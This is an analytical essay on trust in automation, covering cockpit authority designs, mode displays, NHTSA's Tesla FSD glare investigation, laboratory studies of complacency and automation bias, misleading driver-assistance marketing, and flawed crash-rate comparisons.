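Airbus and Boeing are known for taking opposite positions on who should have final authority. In normal law, an Airbus limits bank to 67 degrees even if the pilot holds the stick fully over, and limits the climb to the steepest the wing can sustain without stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. Boeing's stated principle is that the pilot has the final say. On the 777 and 787, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them.

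Boeing and Airbus aircraft also differ in what they let pilots feel. On a Boeing, the two control columns move together and the automatic throttle moves the thrust levers. On most Airbus aircraft, the sidesticks move independently and the thrust levers stay still while the computers change the thrust. An Airbus pilot can rely on simple, consistent handling, while a Boeing pilot gets more information by touch.

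The accidents don't fit the manufacturers' slogans well. Boeing promises pilots the final say, but MCAS overpowered two crews in its aircraft. In 2008, faulty angle-of-attack data triggered the flight protections of a Qantas Airbus A330, which pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The Air France 447 crash isn't evidence against hard limits as such, because the aircraft no longer had them when it stalled. Linked control columns might have shown one co-pilot that the other was pulling back. But in a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, the first officer of a turboprop with linked columns did not correct a captain who was pulling back in a stall.

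Counting accidents won't settle the matter either. Suppose each maker's modern aircraft had ten fatal accidents in a decade, and final authority mattered in one in five. Each maker would then have two relevant accidents, and even if one had four instead, the difference could easily be chance. Airlines, routes and training also differ. Accident records can still show how each design can fail, and in both the 737 MAX and the Qantas A330, software acted forcefully on bad data. Pilots need to know that the software is acting and why, whoever has final authority.

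### What to put on the display, and how much

Designers should put the active mode and its target where people already look. The Commission asked for this after the Strasbourg crash and criticised the small text labels for modes, which pilots have to look at directly and then decode. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude far more than the mode labels, often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes looked at a label without working out its implications. Moving a label to where pilots already look helps them see it, but doesn't help them work out what it implies.

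People also need an alert that they will notice when a mode changes while they are looking elsewhere. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested flight instructors with a device that vibrated on the wrist when the automation changed mode by itself. These instructors detected more of the changes, and detected them faster, than instructors who had only the visual display, and their other visual tasks did not suffer. The San Antonio driver's quick responses to his car's two mode alerts fit this result.

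Modes that are easy to confuse should look and feel different, as the four digits in the A320 and the levers on the Navy's destroyers now do. People also need to see how hard the automation is working. A prominent display of the trim could have shown the pilots of Air France 447 that the tail was holding the nose up. A steady altitude or a straight course can conceal similar effort, as Norman pointed out about autopilots.

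An interface can show what the machine will do next by displaying where it is about to go. A side view of the planned descent that included the mountain would have given the Strasbourg crew a chance to see the collision coming. A car can display its planned path and mark the vehicles it is responding to, so that a driver who is also watching the road can notice any vehicle left unmarked.

More information can worsen an operator's performance or cause annoyance. Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that could brake by itself. Spoken messages describing only the car's action, such as braking, led to poor driving. Messages giving only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, led to better driving, and people preferred them. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, and annoyed drivers may well switch such messages off. The crew of the Lion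 Air flight had plenty of alerts but no explanation, so another light might have made things worse.

Information can also change where people look. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had drivers use a simulated self-driving car in snow, and gave some of them a display of the system's confidence. These drivers took over faster when they had to, but spent more time looking away from the road. This trade-off is good if the display is accurate, but dangerous if it still shows high confidence when the system is failing.

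### Limits the machine does not detect

Some limits are easy to display. The Ford in San Antonio measured its own speed, so an icon could have shown the driver when he was going too fast for cruise control to slow for a stationary vehicle. It is harder to show that glare has blinded a camera, because the software first has to detect the problem from the poor image.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and raised it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026.

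By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The new stage of the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related, and NHTSA is also concerned about the updated software.

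The nine crashes show that the absence of a warning is poor evidence that the cameras can see. They do not give a failure rate, as there are millions of cars and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. A driver may know that the sun is low or the air is dusty and still not know that the software has stopped detecting the car in front. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the impairment, or unaware that they needed to intervene.

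In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver to those it can. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. That change conflicts with the experiments on announcing mode changes, though there may be a reason for it. If dangerous glare occurred on one trip in 1,000, and the software detected it nine times out of ten but also raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary trips, it would give about one correct alert and ten false ones in 1,000 trips. Drivers would soon learn to ignore a loud alarm that was wrong ten times out of 11. If the designers raised the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, the software would miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's data on this trade-off.

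A second kind of sensor can help, since glare that blinds a camera does not affect a radar, and a disagreement between the two is a sign that one may be wrong. The redesigned MCAS also checks for disagreement, but between two sensors of the same kind. Such comparisons fail if the sensors go wrong in the same way. On an A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at nearly the same value, and the flight control computers disregarded the third, which was working.

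Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the false alarms. As of early October, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

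## Overtrust and how trust can be matched to reliability

A driver who gets no warning about glare still has to decide how closely to watch the road, which depends partly on how much he trusts the car. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and he has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as switching the system on or looking away from the road.

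Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs about the machine and in turn shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour unless something else intervenes. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to set it up. A driver who doubts her own night vision may rely on a lane-keeping system she hardly trusts. Attitudes can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while people with low scores detected only 18.7 per cent.

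### Three different failings

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can reliably do in a given situation. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite evidence that the machine is wrong.

Overtrust, automation bias and complacency often occur together, but they don't have to. A driver might believe, correctly, that her car fails to detect one in every 500 stationary vehicles, yet get bored on a long, straight road and read her messages for ten seconds at a time. She does not overtrust the car, because her estimate is right. She does not show automation bias either, because the car has given her no advice and she has seen no evidence against it. But she is complacent, because a car that fails that often needs much closer watching. Teaching her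 the system's limits wouldn't help, because she already knows them.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), classify what people do with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result.

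### Calibration and resolution

Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. It has good resolution if it changes when the machine's capability changes. For example, a lane-keeping system might handle 999 of 1,000 curves in dry weather but only 900 in heavy rain. A driver who always expects it to handle about 950 may be right on average, but she trusts it too little in dry weather and too much in rain.

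Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific to a function or a moment. The Ford in San Antonio could follow moving traffic at motorway speed but would not slow for a stationary vehicle, and a driver who trusts the car as a whole does not distinguish between the two.

They also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: how the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. A driver who knows only how the car has performed discovers each weakness when she encounters it. If she also knows that the car relies on cameras alone, she can anticipate that low sun may be a problem.

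### What 1,000 uneventful trips prove

Suppose a car has completed 1,000 trips without its driver ever needing to step in. If the chance of a failure on any one trip is p, the chance of 1,000 trips without a failure is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000 trips. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trips.)

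At two trips a day, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 means a failure about every 167 days. Over the 500 days the driver has been using the car, that rate would produce three failures on average, with a 1 in 20 chance of none. Most people would nevertheless regard 500 days without a failure as ample proof that the car is reliable. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trips without a failure, or about 411 years.

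The calculation also assumes that future trips will be like past ones. A thousand dry commutes in daylight provide little evidence of how the car will perform on a wet night. And a trip can be uneventful even if the car made a mistake, for example if it failed to detect a vehicle parked safely out of its path. The driver never finds out about such mistakes, so the car seems more reliable to her than it is.

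In a 2015 study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues, 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control used it on public roads ten times over two months. Their trust rose and then levelled off, and they tended to forget limitations they had been told about at the start but had not encountered themselves. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported that volunteers who had used a Volvo with lane centring for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the beginning. Only about ten volunteers took part, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

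### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

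After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Later accounts put the detection rates at 33 and 82 per cent respectively. Some people in the constant-reliability group had automation that was consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. Changes in reliability may themselves have kept the other group checking.

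When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automated routine was. The lapses in monitoring therefore had to do with how people divided their attention between tasks. Drivers on an empty motorway have no second task, but they may take one on by using their phones.

### Following bad advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested automation bias on 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and half also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, while students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted,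 and the students using it followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

Professionals made the same kinds of error. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about half the events that the automation failed to announce. Every pilot who got a false engine-fire message eventually shut the engine down, although the other indicators showed no fire. Two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

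A similar error contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* off Nantucket in 1995, which Lee and See cite as a case of misplaced trust. The satellite receiver had lost its antenna signal more than a day earlier, and the autopilot was following an estimated position that ended up about 17 miles off. One officer did not see a buoy he expected to pass, but reported that he had because the receiver showed the ship on course.

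Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds they then got advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

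People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence for this is rather thin. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so few people were at the top of the knowledge scale. More importantly, the figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how readily people relied on advice, not how often they followed it against the evidence.

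*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a follow-up that deals with this second problem. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

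The cadets' trust also seems to have had better resolution. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds for an extensively tested adviser and in 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

Kahn and her co-authors think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group, and they took the survey three years later. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The survey took 12 minutes, put no lives at stake, and did not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no prompt.

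Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates disuse. They say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, yet they count 1,592 trials for the public, about as many as one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). The "rejections" therefore seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it.

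A driver can look straight at a hazard and still leave the car to deal with it. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object with their eyes on it. Neither reminders to supervise nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. These drivers expected the car to avoid the object, and since they were already looking at it, more frequent checking would not have helped.

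### Is it rational to look away?

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks who checks each as often as he should will still sometimes miss something. To show that he was complacent, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that he checked less often than that.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which one task is automated. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a more costly way. This supports the charge of complacency, at least for that task and set of costs.

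A simple example shows how reliability can make no difference to how often a driver should look up. Suppose he has 3 seconds to spot each hazard. If he glances up every 3 seconds, he catches every hazard, and if he glances up every 6 seconds, he catches half. Halving the number of glances halves both the effort and the benefit, so each glance is worth the same. If one glance is worth the effort, he should look every 3 seconds, and if it isn't, he should never look. The failure rate therefore determines only whether he should look at all, while the speed at which hazards develop determines how often.

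Suppose also that a crash costs $1 million. With one failure in 1,000 hours, looking every 3 seconds saves $1,000 an hour on average, or 83 cents a glance. With one failure in 100,000 hours, a glance saves less than a cent, so a driver who wants to read a message could rationally stop looking.

The driver doesn't know which of these cars he has. If his trips last half an hour, 1,000 uneventful trips are consistent with any failure rate from zero to 6 per 1,000 hours. The manufacturer can estimate the rate from a whole fleet, but an individual driver can't. He may also count only the harm to himself, though the person who died in San Antonio was in the other car. Looking away may be an understandable response to his experience, but he can't judge from that experience whether it is safe.

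### False alarms and too little trust

Disuse of machines can also kill people, so making people trust them less is not the answer. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is, so most alarms are false, as in the glare warning example.

In 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. A radar-based system on the ground could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it to reduce nuisance alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a weapons example, the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

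Drivers are selective about what they switch off. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that, of 184 Hondas it had checked at dealerships, only about a third had lane departure warning on, but all except one had front crash prevention on. A lane warning may sound whenever a driver changes lanes without indicating, which annoys him because he already knows he is changing lanes.

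Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that an aid prone to missing events mainly made people less willing to take its silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. An aid prone to false alarms had the same effect and also made people respond less when it sounded. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch a few more hazards may therefore do more harm than good.

### What helps

Showing people a machine's uncertainty can improve resolution, because it helps them judge when to trust the machine and not just how much to trust it overall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flight instructors an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only its overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence updated throughout the flight. Over 28 simulated approaches, the instructors who saw updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that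 wasn't working. But in Helldin's snow experiment, drivers who saw a confidence display looked away more. Such displays therefore suit a pilot choosing between two procedures better than a driver who has to keep watching the road regardless of what the display shows.

Explanations have worked less well. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues, summarizing other research, say that the most effective designs get people to check the machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation helps if it points to something the person can verify, such as a feature of the aircraft's tail, but otherwise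 it may only make the advice more persuasive.

Exposing people to failures in training works better, but only partly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they should have, and the training did not clearly stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge's objection that staged failures would make operators stop trusting the computer is weaker in training, where the instructor can explain how rare real failures are. A supervised demonstration would let drivers see the car fail to brake for a dummy vehicle, instead of only reading in the manual that it might.

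Accountability can reduce overtrust, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students checked more and made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were accountable for something else or for nothing. In the 1998 study of pilots, externally imposed accountability made no clear difference, but pilots who felt more accountable missed fewer events. Drivers are already legally responsible for what a Level 2 car does, yet some look away. They may go years before anyone asks how well they were watching, whereas the students knew they would be asked about their decisions at the end of the session.

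## The gap between what automation promises and what it delivers

A driver who knows she will be held responsible for a crash may watch more closely, but she still needs to know which hazards the car won't handle. The expectations gap is the difference between what a user expects a system to handle and what it handles reliably. A driver has this gap if she expects her car to brake for every stopped vehicle and it brakes for only nine out of ten, even though most of her trips will seem to confirm her expectation. The gap differs from overtrust in that it is a mistaken belief about a particular task rather than an attitude to the machine.

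Buyers form their first expectations from a system's name and advertising. Their own trips and manufacturers' published safety figures then shape those expectations. The remedy depends on which of these misled a driver, because a more modest name won't help someone who has drawn the wrong conclusion from a year of faultless commuting.

### Names and advertising

In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested how the names of Level 2 systems affect what drivers think is safe to do while the systems are on. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each about two of five systems, chosen at random. The drivers heard only the names, without the brands or any description.

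According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of people asked about Tesla's Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33 per cent thought so for any of the other four systems: Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

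About 800 people answered for each name, so chance can't explain a 15-point difference. People also had the facts nearly backwards, since Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving and Autopilot required hands on the wheel. But the survey probably overstates how much a name matters to owners, who also see the manual, the warnings and the car's behaviour.

A later IIHS study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Autopilot and 202 of ProPILOT Assist. Among Super Cruise users, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users.

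Names alone can't account for that order, because "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed them patting their laps and clapping along to a song (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). The institute thought that design and marketing had both contributed. But the owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of the Autopilot owners under 35. Mueller and colleagues caution that their results may not generalise.

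Those surveys cover products and slogans that have since changed, and there is little newer evidence on what drivers believe. In a 2023 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 22 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car by themselves, and nearly one in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the same survey found a sharp fall in trust. People can evidently distrust automated cars in general and still expect too much of a particular product.

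In July 2026 Economist Enterprise published a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. Specialists' opinions of advertising are also at best indirect evidence of what drivers believe. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers' preferences shifted towards Level 2 over those years, so more people may soon need to know its limits. Better figures may come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), a project due to end in mid-2027.

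A clear display might correct a wrong first impression, but only if drivers understand it. In another study, the IIHS taught half of 80 volunteers what the icons in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz meant, then showed all of them videos filmed from the driver's seat. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. The teaching helped many of those who received it notice when lane centring was inactive, though they often couldn't say why.

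### What half an hour of good driving teaches

A smooth drive can lead people to expect too much of a system even when they have just heard about its limits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the test-track experiments in which 21 of 76 drivers hit an object they were looking at. All the participants worked for Volvo, though not on automation. For half an hour, special software drove their car almost perfectly behind another car at up to 70 km/h. When the car ahead swerved around the object, the drivers had about 3 seconds to act.

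In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself for an object in its path. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at least once. One was asleep when the object appeared, and only six steered around it.

The second experiment used a car that would not brake for the object. Its 16 drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limitations and their own responsibility, and got warnings if they looked away too much. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit a rubbish bag. Seeing the car drift had not led all of them to doubt that it would brake.

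For the third experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days beforehand. It included videos of risky situations and a plain statement that the car did not detect objects on the road. Sixteen of the drivers still crashed. Half of the drivers also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30.

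In the last two experiments, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8. They gave these ratings after the event, so a driver who had done nothing may have reported high trust partly to explain why he hadn't acted. But the interviews also suggest that trust contributed to the crashes. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, believing the car would do it.

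The 28 per cent figure is a poor estimate for real roads because test leaders sat in the car, the stationary car was inflatable, and some participants said afterwards that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. The experiments also can't show how many crashes the training prevented, because nobody drove the non-braking car without detailed instructions. The Volvo team still concluded that automation should either work without relying on the driver or be unmistakably an assistant to an active driver.

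### The legal tests

Tesla's main defence is that it tells drivers to supervise. It does so in its manuals and on its screens, and it repeats in its safety report for FSD that the features do not make the car autonomous. Juries in California found for Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and after the first, jurors said the company had warned drivers clearly enough.

In 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case over whether Tesla had misled buyers, regardless of who was to blame for any crash. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a description on Tesla's website of trips that would need no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla pointed to its disclaimers and argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. In 2024, while the case was pending,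 Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to correct the problem first. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has since sued to reverse the finding.

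The new name at least refers to the driver's duty, but in brackets and after two words that suggest the opposite. Teoh's survey was done before the name changed, so it can't show how much the added word lowers people's expectations.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that no car at the time would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

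In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury had to decide whether the car's design and Tesla's warnings were defective, so its verdict isn't a finding that the name caused the crash. The verdict shows that a warning to supervise won't always protect a manufacturer, even when the driver admits that he wasn't watching. Victor's experiments give some support to that outcome, since an explicit warning can fail to change what a driver expects. But manufacturers can reply that nearly three-quarters of the drivers in those experiments avoided the object.

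### How a crash rate can mislead

Manufacturers also publish crash statistics. After Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". The two figures don't quite agree, because 85 per cent fewer crashes would make a car about 6.7 times as safe (1 ÷ 0.15).

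Comparing crashes per mile can show the effect of automation only if the automated cars and the cars they are compared with are otherwise alike. Suppose automation has no effect, and any car has 1 crash that needs a tow truck per million miles on motorways and 4 on other roads. If automated cars do 90 per cent of their miles on motorways and cars in general do 30 per cent, the automated cars have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 of these crashes per million miles, and cars in general have 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1.

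Suppose that for its own cars the manufacturer counts only crashes that set off an airbag, which are half of the total, but for everyone else it counts every towed vehicle. Suppose also that its cars are newer than average, and that their better brakes and warnings prevent 30 per cent of crashes whether or not the automation is on.

| Differences included, one after another | Automated cars, per million miles | All cars, per million miles | Apparent advantage |
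| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 times |
| Roads and crash definition | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.8 times |
| Roads, crash definition and age of car | 0.46 | 3.1 | 6.8 times |

The automated cars now look almost seven times as safe, although the automation has prevented no crashes. These numbers are invented, but Reuters reported in May 2026 that Tesla's real comparison had the second and third of these faults. Senators Markey and Blumenthal set out the findings in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its fleet with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, although the federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes. It had also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older on average.

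The letter adds that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the 5 seconds before. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the car steers itself towards a barrier and the driver takes control 8 seconds before the crash, Tesla attributes the crash to manual driving. A 30-second window includes some crashes in which the software played no part, but it is the safer choice for a regulator looking for defects. Tesla's count may also omit some of the worst crashes, because a car can't send data if the impact destroys its transmitter.

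The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading comparison on purpose. The statistics alone can't establish that, and the senators don't calculate how much of the claimed advantage would remain in a fair comparison. Their letter also quotes former Tesla employees who labelled video from the cars and described repeated failures, including a crash into a concrete wall. The accounts show that the software could fail in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did, particularly if Tesla sent the employees clips because something had gone wrong.

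Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct Tesla's older figures for Autopilot. The crash rate appeared 43 per cent lower with Autopilot on than with it off. After he adjusted for the larger share of motorway driving, the difference shrank to 10 per cent, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, the rate with Autopilot was 11 per cent higher. He had to estimate the adjustments from other data, so the results are weak evidence that Autopilot was harmful, but better evidence that most of its apparent benefit came from where people used it.

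The crash rate of a Level 2 system measures the car and its driver together. Suppose the software alone would crash 10 times per million miles, and attentive drivers prevent 95 per cent of those crashes, leaving 0.5. If drivers hear that the car is ten times safer than a person and pay less attention, preventing only 80 per cent, the rate rises to 2. An accurate safety figure could therefore become inaccurate because drivers believed it.

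A sounder 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation. She found no reduction in crashes that she could attribute to partial automation, whereas many such studies have found that automatic emergency braking reduces crashes. Her result doesn't exclude a small benefit, because owners use partial automation for only some of their driving. If they used it for 10 per cent of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes in those miles, their overall crash rate would fall by only about 2 per cent, which a study could easily miss. But if it made cars seven or ten times as safe, the reduction should be detectable even with such limited use.

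### Who reports the crashes

Official crash counts can exaggerate how dangerous one manufacturer's system is compared with others. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at impact or shortly before it. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the reported incidents, mainly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often depend on a complaint or a police report to learn of a crash.

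If two manufacturers' cars each had 1,000 such crashes, and one manufacturer learned of 900 and the other of 160, the first would account for 85 per cent of the reports, although its cars were no more dangerous. The NTSB identified the same weakness in NHTSA's data when it investigated the BlueCruise crashes. It found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, and that Ford's data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive.

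NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of cars or the miles they have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports. The agency says the reporting rule is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank manufacturers. Senator Markey's office replied that companies are meanwhile advertising with statistics that the regulator can't check. The two senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, road type, crash severity and the method behind any public safety claim. Those data would allow a fairer comparison, which might benefit Tesla because its share of the raw count would matter less.

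They also complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reports as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same question about how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Without the details, an outsider can't tell whether the driver was looking at the road or expected the car to brake.

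### Test results and the field

Armed forces can misjudge a system if they test it in one setting and use it in another. According to ARI, Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage software, at first had representative training images only from US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, they found it would not be useful, and satellite images of Ukraine had to be added to its training data. The software would presumably still have done well in a test on the earlier images.

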